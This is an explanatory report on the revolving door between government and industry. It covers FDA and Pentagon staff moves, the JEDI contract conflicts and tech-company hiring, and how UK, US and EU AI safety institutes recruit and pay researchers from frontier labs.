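Comparing the same lobbyists before and after the senator's departure makes it easier to separate contacts from knowledge, because a lobbyist whose old boss leaves loses a contact in the Senate but still knows its procedures. The fall could have another explanation if senators tend to leave when their influence, or their former staff's business, is already declining. According to a passage from the paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010), the fall was out of line with earlier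 trends and also appeared in a small group of unexpected departures, which partly answers this concern.

The 24 percent figure shows that a large part of what clients were buying was access to a particular person. It understates the full value of the lobbyists' contacts, because they presumably knew other people in Congress too. It doesn't show that any law changed, since clients may pay for a meeting that accomplishes nothing. Companies with more money can buy more access. Brezis and Cariolle found that, among the 20 largest diversified American banks, the top five were more likely to hire the regulators with the most valuable experience and connections. They argue that the revolving door therefore gives some firms more influence than their competitors, even within one industry.

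### Counting moves in medicine and defense

Much of the public argument about the revolving door concerns drug reviewers and Pentagon officials, but the best-known figures for both are counts of people. A 2016 study in The BMJ by Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad examined 55 reviewers of blood and cancer drugs at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Of the 26 who left the agency, 15 later worked or consulted for the drug industry, according to KFF Health News' *When Drug Reviewers Leave The FDA, They Often Work For Pharma*. Those 15 were 27 percent of all the reviewers in the study.

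Bien and Prasad did not examine whether those 15 had been more generous to drug companies. Mezher (2016), in *FDA and the Public Interest*, quotes them as concerned by the numbers, although they thought the move from regulating companies to advising them seemed logical. Prasad told The Scientist that the prospect of an industry job "may make you more likely to want to be agreeable". That is a reasonable hypothesis, but the study found no impropriety and had no comparison group. Cancer specialists leaving the FDA have a limited choice of employers, and many cancer specialists who were never regulators also work for drug companies.

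The journal Science reported a similar count in 2018. Of 16 FDA medical examiners who had left the agency, 11 went to companies they had regulated, according to the law journal article *FDA's Revolving Door*. This count is more useful because it connects officials with particular companies, but it covers only 16 people and doesn't show how they had treated those companies.

People often cite this count together with a different investigation from the same issue. Piller (2018), in *Hidden Conflicts?*, traced payments to 107 physicians who had advised the FDA on 28 drugs. A majority later received money for travel, consulting or research from the makers of those drugs or from competitors, and seven received more than $1 million. These physicians were outside advisers, not FDA staff, so they aren't examples of the revolving door in the usual sense. Some of the payments supported research, which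 companies might have funded anyway because the physicians were leading experts. A payment made after a vote could be a reward for it, but showing this would require comparing advisers who voted for a drug with similar advisers who voted against it.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 1,718 former senior or acquisition officials working for 14 major defense contractors in 2019. Of these, 1,616 were former acquisition officials, who handle the Pentagon's purchases, and 102 were former generals, admirals or senior civilians, according to *1,700 Former Acquisition Officials Moved on to Defense Contractors, Report Finds* (2021), a Military.com article.

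GAO, unlike the Revolving Door Project, also gave the number of people who could have made such a move. Between 2014 and 2019, 100,660 senior and acquisition officials left the Defense Department, so the 1,718 who worked for these contractors were about 1.7 percent of them. The share was higher among all other departing personnel, at about 2.5 percent (35,314 out of 1,397,222).

Their moves may still do harm, because one general on a contractor's board may have more influence than a hundred former mechanics on its factory floor. The two groups also differ in age and skills, and ethics rules may have kept some officials away. GAO counted only people who worked for the 14 companies in 2019, so it missed anyone at a smaller contractor.

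An earlier GAO report came closer to measuring conflicts of interest. Fifty-two contractors employed 2,435 former senior and acquisition officials in 2006. From a sample, GAO estimated that at least 422 could have worked on contracts related to their former agencies, and at least nine on the same contracts they had been responsible for in government. These figures are better for judging risk than the total number of hires, but we can't tell from them whether the government overpaid for anything.

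### Where officials were lenient and where they were strict

The studies of decisions, careers, prices and income support different mechanisms, and one study can support more than one.

| Study | People studied | Mechanism the result fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Tabakovic and Wollmann | Patent examiners | Leniency towards likely employers |
| Cornaggia and colleagues | Credit rating analysts | Leniency towards the future employer only |
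| Kempf | Analysts of securitized debt | Showing skill |
| deHaan and colleagues | SEC lawyers | Showing skill, with some signs of leniency |
| Lucca and colleagues | Bank regulators | Demand for knowledge of the rules |
| Shive and Forster | Former regulators at financial firms | Use of knowledge after the move |
| Blanes i Vidal and colleagues | Former Senate staff | Contacts |
| Luechinger and Moser | Defense Department appointees | Contacts, knowledge or expected favors |

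Apart from the small test of SEC recruits, none of these studies directly tests whether officials absorb an industry's outlook. Such cultural capture would affect officials who never leave, and most of these studies use those officials as the comparison group. If an entire agency thought like the industry, comparing those who left with those who stayed would not reveal it.

Leniency was clearest when the person judging a case could tell that it involved a likely employer. A patent examiner can see which law firm is handling an application, and the analyst is rating the company she will join. SEC lawyers also know who is defending a case, but they can impress many law firms at once by being hard to beat. An official who tests frontier AI models is more like the patent examiner, because only a few companies build such models and any of them might want to hire her.

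How much discretion an official has probably matters too. A patent examiner decides more or less alone, and hardly anyone checks her work. The SEC cases averaged more than two lawyers each, so a lawyer who wanted to go easy on a company might have had to persuade or deceive her colleagues.

It is less certain how much visibility matters. Future employers can judge an SEC lawyer's toughness in court, whereas one generous patent decision is easy to overlook among a million. But analysts inflated some credit ratings even though ratings are meant for investors to read and rival agencies often rate the same companies. Visibility may limit how far people go without stopping them altogether.

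These explanations are tentative, because the studies differ in method as well as setting. The patent study compared how one examiner treated different firms, while the SEC study mostly compared one lawyer with another and could not include cases the SEC never brought. Researchers might have found favoritism at the SEC too if they had data like the patent office's.

The patent results also suggest a limit to recusal. Recusing an official from cases involving a company with which she is discussing a job would deal with the most obvious conflict, and she could still impress employers with her other work. But patent examiners were also more generous to neighboring firms that never hired them, and such a rule would not have covered those cases.

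## How did large technology companies exchange staff with government before frontier AI?

Technology companies and the US government exchanged staff on a large scale well before the frontier AI labs became important. *Google's US Revolving Door*, one well-known attempt to measure this, covers only Google during the Obama administration and lists 258 moves by 251 people. The nonprofit Campaign for Accountability published it in April 2016 through its Google Transparency Project, now the Tech Transparency Project.

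The researchers searched online profiles for "Google" alongside terms such as "White House" or "Congress", added cases from lobbying records, and checked job dates where they could. They included people who had held another job in between. They counted Google's main law firms and lobbyists as part of Google, along with a data company whose only investor was Eric Schmidt, who had run Google until 2011. They counted election campaigns as part of government. A campaign worker who later joined one of Google's law firms could therefore appear in the count without having worked for either Google or the government.

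| Part of government | Moves to Google or related firms | Moves from them |
|---|---|---|
| White House | 22 | 31 |
| Defense, intelligence and national security | 25 | 3 |
| State Department | 18 | 5 |
| Federal Communications Commission | 6 | 3 |

Most people in the count moved from government to Google. The Next Web (2016) reported that 61 people, about a quarter of the total, moved the other way. The 31 people counted as moving to the White House include some who joined federal advisory boards and kept their company jobs, so the White House is not a clear exception to this pattern.

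Campaign for Accountability would not say who paid for the work. *Oracle Is Funding a New Anti-Google Group* (Roberts, 2016) reports that an Oracle executive confirmed the company was one of many contributors and said the data came entirely from public records. Oracle, a software company, was then suing Google over intellectual property. Its money may help explain why the project counted only Google's moves. Like the Revolving Door Project's list of Biden officials, the count therefore has nothing to compare its total with.

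Some individual cases are more informative than the total. Andrew McLaughlin left Google to become a deputy chief technology officer at the White House, and was reprimanded in 2010 for discussing policy with Google from a personal email account. Before Joshua Wright became a commissioner at the Federal Trade Commission, he co-wrote Google-funded papers that urged the agency not to sue the company. As a commissioner, he had to recuse himself from Google matters, but Google's main outside law firm for antitrust cases still hired him after he left.

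### Engineers in the digital services

The Obama administration had sought out some of these recruits. HealthCare.gov, the website where Americans could buy insurance under the president's health law, failed when it opened in October 2013. Contractors had built it, and the government had too few engineers of its own to see how badly the work was going. Engineers from technology companies, including Mikey Dickerson of Google, helped repair the site.

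In 2014 the administration set up two permanent teams to bring in such people. 18F built software for federal agencies, and the US Digital Service, which Dickerson led, advised on large technology projects. The Trump administration closed 18F in 2025 and turned the Digital Service into the Department of Government Efficiency.

By April 2016 the two teams employed 18 former Google staff, according to the Tech Transparency Project, which presented them as part of Google's influence. A government that wanted people who had run very large websites would also have hired from Google. To learn whether the recruits improved public services, we would have to compare the cost and reliability of their projects with those of similar projects they didn't work on.

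The Tech Transparency Project also found that four officials who came from Google, including Dickerson, met Google representatives at the White House within two years of leaving the company. It called this a potential violation of the administration's ethics rules. Such rules can limit the benefit of hiring an engineer from industry, because her former colleagues may be the best people to ask about a technical problem, though they are also the people most likely to want something from her.

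### From Amazon to the Pentagon and back

The Pentagon had its own team of this kind, the Defense Digital Service, which hired Deap Ubhi in August 2016. Ubhi had worked for Amazon's cloud computing business until that January, then founded a restaurant reservation company, Tablehero. He could not work on matters involving Amazon for a year after leaving the company.

That year had ended by September 2017, when the Pentagon began planning what became the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract. The contract would pay one company up to $10 billion over ten years to supply cloud computing to the whole department. Ubhi joined a small team that studied what the market could offer. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Report on the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) Cloud Procurement* (2020) describes what he did next.

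Nine days after joining the project, Ubhi contacted his former supervisor at Amazon about a job. On October 3 he promised to return, and the same day he drafted a description of the problem the new cloud system was supposed to solve. Later that month he attended meetings at which Amazon, Microsoft and Google each described their services to the Pentagon. He formally accepted Amazon's offer on October 27.

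The inspector general found that he had lied three times. He told Amazon that Pentagon ethics officials had approved the job talks, though he had never mentioned the talks to them. He then told a lawyer at the Defense Digital Service, and later an ethics lawyer, that he had to step aside because Amazon might buy Tablehero. Amazon had already turned Tablehero down in December 2016. The Pentagon learned the truth only in February 2019, when Amazon disclosed it during a lawsuit over the contract.

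The inspector general concluded Ubhi had broken ethics and procurement rules and believed his false statements were also a crime. Federal prosecutors declined to bring a case and gave no reason. Ubhi had already left, so the Pentagon could not discipline him. The inspector general could only recommend a note in his personnel file and a warning to the office that handles security clearances.

The inspector general found that Ubhi had no effect on the contract. He worked on the project for about seven weeks, before the Pentagon had asked for bids or settled its requirements. Colleagues rewrote his draft because they thought it was poor. Much more senior officials decided to use a single supplier, and they were still arguing about that choice in April 2018, five months after he left. In October 2019 the Pentagon chose Microsoft.

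Microsoft's win is weaker evidence than it seems that Ubhi did no harm, because an official's efforts to favor one bidder can be outweighed by stronger pressure against that bidder. Amazon claimed that the White House had exerted such pressure, but the inspector general could not fully investigate because Pentagon lawyers told witnesses not to answer questions about their communications with the White House. The timing and the drafting history are better evidence, since they show how little of Ubhi's work survived.

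Oracle, which had failed to meet the contract's minimum requirements, argued in court that conflicts of interest had spoiled the process. The Court of Federal Claims rejected this in 2019. It called Ubhi and two other officials "bit players" who should not have worked on the project for some or all of the time they did. On appeal, the Federal Circuit agreed in *Oracle America Inc. v. United States* (2020), which describes some of the conduct as "troubling" but holds that a conflict of interest cancels a contract only if the conflict materially affected the contract. The Pentagon's contracting officer had examined this question and found no effect. Judges must accept such a finding if it is rational, so the ruling is weaker independent confirmation than it may appear.

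In a 2021 memo, *New allegations regarding DoD OIG JEDI review*, Senator Grassley's staff found it odd that the inspector general could confirm misconduct by individuals and still clear the contracting process. Scott Amey of the Project on Government Oversight told Defense Daily that JEDI was "the poster child for a procurement gone wrong". The inspector general never interviewed Ubhi, who refused on his lawyer's advice. But the critics did not identify any decision that Ubhi changed.

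Stacy Cummings, a senior procurement official, also had a conflict of interest. She owned between $15,001 and $50,000 of stock in Microsoft, the eventual winner, when she made recommendations on whether to change or continue the procurement. Microsoft was then one of the two remaining bidders. The inspector general found that she too had broken the rules but had not influenced the award.

The safeguards failed in Ubhi's case because they depended on his honesty. Pentagon lawyers briefed him on the rules and asked about his investments, but relied on him to report any job talks. Amazon relied on him to report what the ethics officials had said. If Amazon had asked the Pentagon for written confirmation, it would probably have discovered the first lie before he accepted the job.

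### Eric Schmidt's advisory posts

Unlike Ubhi, who hid his interests from his employer, Eric Schmidt reported his to the government. The dispute was about whether the public should have seen them too. Schmidt led the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon on technology, from 2016 to 2020, according to *Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2025), a biography prepared for a congressional hearing. When he took the post, he was still executive chairman of Google's parent company. He also chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018.

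In its final report, published in March 2021, the commission recommended that the government double its spending on non-defense AI research each year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. It also proposed an academy to train technical civil servants and a reserve corps of technologists who would work for the government part-time. EPIC, an American privacy group, noted that many of the commission's recommendations influenced legislation almost immediately.

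In October 2022, CNBC reported that Schmidt had invested in Beacon, a logistics startup that uses AI, five months after his appointment to the commission, and had made several more direct investments in AI startups while he was chairman (reposted by the website Stare Into The Lights My Pretties as *Google’s Eric Schmidt Helped Write AI Laws Without Disclosing Investments*). In December, Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2022) pointed to companies in his portfolio that had won multimillion-dollar Pentagon contracts. Warren wrote that his investments and the lack of public disclosure made the boards look like tools for "influence-peddling and profiteering".

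EPIC had asked for Schmidt's conflict-of-interest disclosure to the commission. It ran to 38 pages, far longer than the other members' disclosures, and the government withheld all of it. People reading the commission's advice therefore could not check his interests, though government lawyers could.

CNBC found no sign that Schmidt had broken any ethics rule or law. Congress had intended the commission to include people from industry. Its other members included the chief executives of Oracle and of Amazon's cloud business and the chief scientific officer of Microsoft, whose companies were likely to gain from higher federal spending on AI. The commission could not award contracts. Many people with no AI investments also wanted the government to spend more on research, so the commission's recommendation to do so is not evidence that Schmidt's investments influenced it.

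Walter Shaub, a former head of the federal ethics office, thought Schmidt should not have invested in AI while he led the commission. In remarks to CNBC that Newsio (2022) reposted, he suggested that Schmidt could at least have published his full financial disclosure. The commission would have kept Schmidt's expertise if he had done so, which makes disclosure a much easier demand to accept than a ban on members from industry.

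After the commission closed, Schmidt and two of its other leaders formed a successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, with money from a Schmidt fund. Schmidt could then keep promoting the public commission's ideas through a private organization. EPIC objected to a blog post in which the new group dismissed protective AI regulation as "virtue signaling".

### Nick Clegg and Google's hires in Europe

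In Europe, too, most of the recorded moves were from government to the companies. The Tech Transparency Project's *Google's European Revolving Door* found at least 80 moves between Google and European governments over about a decade. In 65 cases Google hired an official, and in 15 a Google employee took a government post. The hires included a former Lithuanian ambassador and an adviser to a French member of the European Parliament, who both joined Google as lobbyists in 2015. The group thought Google wanted to head off antitrust action and privacy rules.

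Nick Clegg was the most prominent European politician to join a large technology company. He was Britain's deputy prime minister from 2010 to 2015 and joined Facebook in 2018 to run its global affairs. City AM's *Why Westminster’s finest keep ending up on Big Tech’s payroll* reports that he answered directly to Mark Zuckerberg for six years and accumulated shares worth more than $19 million. He later joined the board of Nscale, a British company that rents out computing power for AI.

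British rules restrict what former ministers may do for two years after they leave office, and Clegg had been out of office for three when Facebook hired him. His party was no longer in power, so Facebook probably did not hire him mainly for his contacts in the British cabinet. Clegg had also been a member of the European Parliament and knew how governments negotiate, which would have been useful to a company facing new EU rules. City AM describes his job as closer to diplomacy than to lobbying and treats it as the model for later hires, including OpenAI's hiring of George Osborne, a former British finance minister.

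### How frontier AI differs

Some of these problems also apply to frontier AI, and others become harder to manage. Like frontier AI, JEDI had few suppliers, since only Amazon and Microsoft met its minimum requirements. But an engineer who understood cloud computing could find work at thousands of companies that used it, while a tester of frontier models has only a few likely employers.

Recusal is also harder when few people have the necessary skills. When Ubhi stepped aside, colleagues took over his work and apparently improved it, but a government testing team may have only two or three people who understand a particular danger. If one of them comes from the lab whose model is being tested, the team must either let her work on it or lose much of its expertise on that danger. She is also unlikely to be a "bit player", because a small team may base its conclusions on her judgment.

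Cummings could have sold her Microsoft shares on any trading day. Shares in a privately held lab such as OpenAI are harder to sell, because they have no open market and the company can restrict transfers. An official who wants to sell such shares to end a conflict of interest may need her former employer's help.

The Pentagon was a customer in the JEDI case, and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating Google when some of the agency's staff left to work for the company. With frontier AI, the same government may both test a lab's models and buy them. A bad test result could lose the lab a contract and embarrass the agency that chose its model, so a government tester may face pressure from within government as well as from a possible future employer.

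## How do government AI institutes recruit researchers from AI companies?

A government that wants to test frontier models has to recruit from a small group of people, many of whom could earn far more at an AI company. Britain has probably had the most success. UK AISI pays its researchers about twice their civil service base salary and can hire from almost any country. CAISI, its American counterpart, has a much smaller budget and has had trouble keeping a director. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act, has more legal power than either but hires under stricter rules.

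### Ian Hogarth and the British taskforce

UK AISI began in 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million, more than double the EU office's budget, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. That June, the government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had backed dozens of AI startups, to chair it. Two months earlier he had warned in the Financial Times against a race to build "God-like AI".

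The government said that Hogarth had agreed to several measures to manage his conflicts of interest, including divestiture, or selling his personal holdings, in companies that built foundation models (large general-purpose models) or safety tools for them. Divestiture makes more sense than recusal for the chair of a testing body, since he could hardly withdraw from every discussion of a leading lab. But it doesn't end an investor's friendships in the industry or stop him from investing in it again later.

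Hogarth told Transformer that the institute worked like "great startups within government", free of much of the usual bureaucracy. Its best-known technical recruit was Geoffrey Irving, who had led research teams at OpenAI and then Google DeepMind. He agreed to join in December 2023 and started the following April. Jade Leung, who came from OpenAI, helped set up the institute and build its research program.

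Recruits this senior can change what an institute works on. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving recalls asking what he would do there, since others were already running the tests of dangerous capabilities. Someone asked what he thought, and he filled a whiteboard with topics. He went on to spend most of his time on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

In August 2025 the AI Security Institute said it had around 250 staff, about 90 of them technical. *Director AISI*, its June 2026 advertisement for a new director, lists about 200 staff, over 100 of them technical. The technical share therefore seems to have risen from just over a third to about half, unless the institute changed how it counted. Its published figures don't show how many of these people came from frontier AI companies. The institute's *About* page mentions only experience in "industry, academic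 and nonprofit labs", which could include a university department.

The institute's funding has also outlasted the initial political interest. The government gave it £240 million in its June 2025 spending plans, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. A researcher deciding whether to leave a secure job would want to know that the institute will still exist in two years.

### Which British rules changed

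The most important change was to pay. In October 2025 the institute advertised a research post whose salary bands appear in IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*. The base salary was £68,770 at both of the top two levels. On top of this came a "technical talent allowance":

| Level | Base salary | Allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | £68,770 | £56,230–66,230 | £125,000–135,000 |
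| 7 | £68,770 | £76,230 | £145,000 |

At level 7 the allowance is larger than the base salary. The institute could pay this much because the post was outside the pay framework that normally covers digital and data specialists in the civil service.

Staff can spend the allowance as they like, but it doesn't count towards their pensions. According to the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page, the employer contributes 28.97 percent of base salary, or about £19,900 a year at level 7. If the whole £145,000 counted, the contribution would be about £42,000. The allowance is therefore a cheaper way for the government to compete than a higher base salary, and it is more useful to staff who plan to stay for three years than to those planning to stay until retirement.

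The institute advertised the director's job at £100,000 to £162,500, so a director at the bottom of that range would earn much less than a senior researcher.

The second change concerned nationality. The institute can hire people from nearly any country for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, while its policy and operations staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules. Some posts need no security vetting, but others require a clearance that usually depends on how long the applicant has recently lived in the UK. The standard clearance usually requires at least two years, and the highest level usually requires ten. The research post advertised in 2025 required the standard clearance, so an engineer of an eligible nationality who had just arrived from San Francisco might not have qualified.

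Technical candidates submit a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills tests, and have two to four interviews. A lab researcher would probably find this process familiar. Even for non-technical jobs, the institute doesn't require answers in the rigid format that civil service interviewers often expect.

DSIT (2026), then the institute's parent department, also reported setting up a recruitment team to find leading AI specialists for the wider department. Andy Burnham's new government disbanded DSIT that summer and moved its work into a larger department. Computer Weekly reported that Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that a reorganization like this would take 12 months, which he called "an eternity in AI".

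### Paul Christiano and the American founding team

The US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, announced most of its leadership in April 2024. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo made Paul Christiano its head of AI safety. Christiano had led research at OpenAI on making language models behave as intended, then founded the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit where METR began. He was the only founding leader known mainly for work at a frontier lab and in AI safety research. Elizabeth Kelly, the director, had been a White House adviser, and Elham Tabassi, the chief technology officer, came from NIST itself.

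A month before the announcement, VentureBeat reported that some NIST staff were threatening to resign if Christiano got the job. Its unnamed sources feared that his links with effective altruism would damage the institute's objectivity. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI causing a catastrophe. Raimondo publicly defended the new leaders as the best in their fields, which answered doubts about Christiano's competence but not his critics' main objection, which was to his outlook.

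Christiano's critics reportedly worried that he might exaggerate the dangers of AI, not that he would favor OpenAI. People usually fear roughly the opposite from an industry recruit. In both cases, the worry is that a recruit will bring in the assumptions of the group where he learned his skills. In 2024 few people had experience testing models for catastrophic risks, and many of them knew one another and shared some concerns about AI's dangers. NIST would have found it hard to hire someone with that experience who didn't hold some of those views.

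The US government sped up its hiring for AI jobs but did not raise the pay much. In late 2023 the federal personnel office let agencies hire some AI specialists without the usual ranking of candidates. But ordinary federal pay scales stop a little below $200,000.

The center's budget limits it further. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* put its allocation in November 2026 at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. That sum would pay 50 people at $200,000 each, with nothing left for computing, offices or pensions. The center can borrow staff or equipment from elsewhere in government, so its budget doesn't strictly limit its size, but it couldn't build a team like the British one with that money. OpenAI, whose models the center tests, has asked policymakers to give the center more funding and support.

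The center also offers recruits little stability. It hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* The Associated Press reported other departures and found that the center had stopped publishing its research, which may put off scientists who want to publish their work.

### Contracts and citizenship in Brussels

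The AI Office has to enforce the law against labs, so it may need people who know how labs work even more than the testing institutes do, but it has found such people hard to hire. The Commission opened its first call for technology specialists in March 2024 (ERA Portal Austria, *European AI Office seeks technology specialists*, 2024). That round and another in July produced 27 specialists.

By the autumn of 2025 the office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, but it seems to have fallen short. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, it had 140 staff in 2026, 40 of them working on AI safety. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had argued that the safety and compliance units alone needed at least 200.

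The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invited applications for about 40 more posts in 2027, if the budget allows. The jobs are for contract agents, who get a one-year contract that the Commission can extend to a total of six years. The Commission's other kind of temporary post is for temporary agents, who fill vacant positions for a set time or do highly specialized work.

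Engineers who want one of the new posts must be EU citizens and know two EU languages. They fill in a form and register in a separate EU recruitment database. When a vacancy comes up, the office searches the forms for the best matches and may invite those candidates to an interview or a multiple-choice test. Candidates must pass the test before the Commission can hire them, but passing doesn't guarantee a job. The Commission set an application deadline of September 8, 2026 for posts it would fill over the following year.

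Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, told Transformer that some candidates had taken other jobs while they waited. His organization helps fund Transformer's publisher, but the vacancies at the top of the EU AI Office support his complaint. Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but both that post and head of the safety unit were still empty the following autumn. Petropoulos and Reddel urged the Commission in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* not to give the adviser's job to one of its own officials. They thought the office would struggle to attract other scientists without a well-qualified leader.

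Nationality also affects hiring in a less formal way. The European Commission (2026) encourages applicants from 14 countries that are underrepresented among its staff, including Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, but reserves no posts for them and promises to choose on merit. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, doubted there was a fixed quota but thought there was an unstated political wish for balance. According to Transformer, this pressure has slowed hiring and shrunk the pool of candidates.

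The office has still attracted some people with relevant experience. Jan Brauner, the first member of its safety unit, came from the University of Oxford and the research organization RAND. Simon Möller came from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from UK AISI.

The AI Act also gives the AI Office a panel of outside scientists, who advise it on general-purpose models and can warn it of serious risks. Article 68 requires panel members to be independent of any company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models, and to declare their interests publicly. The AI Office must also have procedures for preventing conflicts of interest. These rules clearly exclude a lab's current employees. They are less clear about a professor who left a lab last year or whose students a lab pays, but the public declaration at least lets outsiders judge those ties.

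### How large is the pay cut?

Transformer reported that technical workers at top AI companies can easily earn seven figures, and that a few receive hundreds of millions of dollars. For a rough comparison with the published salaries, the table uses $1 million for lab pay and converts pounds at $1.33.

| Employer | Top of the pay range | Gap to a $1 million lab package |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, senior researcher | about $193,000 | about $807,000 |
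| US federal scale | just under $200,000 | about $800,000 |
| EU AI Office | about $120,000 | about $880,000 |

A senior researcher who spent three years at UK AISI would give up about $2.4 million before tax. Someone who stayed at the AI Office for a full six-year contract would give up about $5.3 million.

These figures are probably too high for most recruits. A package of $1 million is realistic for experienced people at the leading companies, but a recent graduate would earn less. Lab packages also usually include shares, which may be hard to sell or lose their value. The European salary is worth more than it appears because EU staff pay little tax. The European AI Office's legal and policy officers earn between €4,100 and €8,600 a month, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Job Opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy Backgrounds* (2024). Michael McNamara,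 an Irish member of the European Parliament, said these would be good salaries in almost any other sector.

Britain's special allowance therefore narrows the pay gap with other employers much more than the gap with the labs. Without it, a level 7 researcher would earn about $91,000, less than many ordinary software engineers. With it, someone who already wants the job can afford to take it, though few people would choose it for the money.

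In the earlier invented example, the pay gap was $450,000, so raising an official's chance of a lab offer by 20 percentage points was worth $90,000 to her. The same increase would be worth about $161,000 to the British researcher in the table.

### Why researchers accept it

Irving gave two main reasons for leaving DeepMind. He thought AI safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself, so governments needed to understand the risks and help companies coordinate. He also thought he could achieve more at the institute, because very few senior researchers worked close to policy. Almost everyone he consulted agreed.

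His third reason was more personal. Safety research at a lab can make AI safer, but it can also speed up AI development. Irving believed such work was often worth doing, but he found the arguments "uneasy to live in day to day", and government work was a relief. This suggests that institutes recruit disproportionately from lab employees who already have doubts about the race between companies. If so, former employers may have less influence over these recruits than one would expect from their CVs.

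Some recruits join government institutes without having worked at an AI company. In a New York Times report that Asharq Al-Awsat published in Arabic, Satariano and Mozur described Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who joined after graduating from Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. He leads the team that attacks the safeguards of new models.

The AI Security Institute offers researchers access to models before their release, plenty of computing power, and freedom to do research without having to ship a product. It also promises political influence. An engineer at a large lab may have better equipment but is unlikely to brief ministers, whereas the institute told applicants in its *Frontier Research Engineer, Security* advertisement that it had "direct lines to No. 10", the Prime Minister's office.

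In 2024, Irving still thought that most of the safety research he cared about was better done inside companies, because they had more access to advanced models. In *Reflections on AISI*, which he wrote as he prepared to leave in 2026, he called this "a bad take" and blamed it partly on his "AI lab blinders". He now thought that safety teams in companies tended to pursue a narrow range of strategies, partly because of groupthink. By his account, he had brought some of the labs' assumptions into government and dropped them while working there. An institute that hires many people from the same few labs at once might correct such assumptions more slowly.

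Both of Irving's essays were also recruitment appeals, so he had good reason to stress the attractions of the job. Someone writing such an appeal is unlikely to say that two years in government would raise a recruit's later salary at a lab. Job prospects after government may still matter, especially to younger staff, who gain early experience with unreleased models from several companies.

### Where they go next

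The best-known people to leave UK AISI have mostly stayed in public policy or nonprofit research. Irving left for family reasons and moved back to the San Francisco area, where he planned to start a nonprofit, while continuing to advise the institute. Antony Declercq, who worked there on AI regulation design, now studies similar questions at RAND's European branch, according to RAND's *Antony Declercq*. Oliver Ilott, the institute's former head, became a more senior civil servant responsible for AI. Transformer reported in *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* that Adam Beaumont replaced him at the institute.

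Leung gave up her two full-time posts at the end of September 2026, citing personal circumstances. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would stay on as the institute's vice-chair and take a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. The institute retained some of Irving's and Leung's knowledge by keeping them as advisers, but still had to replace their daily work. In October it was inviting interest from possible research directors.

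In the United States, Elizabeth Kelly moved from running the AI Safety Institute to a job at Anthropic, one of the companies whose models it tested. In Europe, the institutes also compete with each other. At least two people left the AI Office for UK AISI in 2025, the reverse of Grosse-Holz's move. They could earn more at the British institute without joining a company.

These cases are weak evidence that British researchers rarely go to labs, because they involve senior people, who attract press coverage and often have a choice of jobs. A lab that wanted to learn how the institute tests models might prefer to hire a younger engineer from there, and few outsiders would notice. UK AISI asks a new director to stay for at least three years, but this isn't binding on either side.

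## How do secondments and fellowships bring technical experts into government?

A researcher who leaves a lab for UK AISI usually resigns, but governments can also borrow experts through secondments (temporary placements with a right to return to the old employer) and fellowships (fixed-term posts, often paid for by a foundation or scientific society). These arrangements help governments that can't match industry salaries, because someone else may cover part of the cost and the expert gives up less. However, an official may then owe her salary or her next job to an organization with an interest in her work.

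### The Intergovernmental Personnel Act

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets US federal agencies borrow staff from universities, state, local and tribal governments, federally funded research centers and some nonprofits. Companies can't take part, so CAISI couldn't borrow an OpenAI engineer this way, but it could borrow a computer science professor and perhaps an employee of a nonprofit evaluator.

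The federal Office of Personnel Management's *Intergovernment Personnel Act* sets out the terms for lending staff to federal agencies. A nonprofit must show an agency its bylaws and proof of its tax status, and one agency's approval applies across the government. The person on loan must have spent at least 90 days in a career job at the home organization. A placement lasts up to two years, and the agency can extend it by two more. The agreement should guarantee the person's old job or a comparable one. Agencies shouldn't offer permanent posts to people on loan, and the placement ends at once if the home organization stops employing them.

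The two organizations negotiate who pays the expert's salary. Usually the home organization keeps paying it, and the agency reimburses all, some or none of it. An agency can therefore bring in a professor who earns more than the federal pay scale allows, though some agencies set their own limits.

GAO's *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022) examined how four agencies used the law. Officials liked it because they could bring people in faster than through normal hiring. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used it to recruit a manager for AI programs. DARPA officials said the manager's work led to major advances in voice recognition. But agencies mostly found people through existing professional relationships instead of advertising, which favored people officials already knew.

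Borrowed staff made up less than 1 percent of the civilian workforce at each agency. Officials told GAO that few of their colleagues knew about the scheme, and that some candidates turned down offers because of limits on what they could do afterwards. OPM didn't have complete data on how often agencies used the law, and it rejected GAO's recommendation to collect that data.

### Fellowships and the Pentagon's exchange

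The Presidential Innovation Fellowship brings experienced technologists into federal agencies for a year at government expense. Its 2026 class had 17 people at 10 agencies, according to FedScoop's *GSA announces a fresh cohort of Presidential Innovation Fellows*. Two went to NIST, CAISI's parent body. The program doesn't give fellows a right to return to their previous jobs. Its short appointments are also easy to cut, and the Trump administration dismissed some fellows in February 2025.

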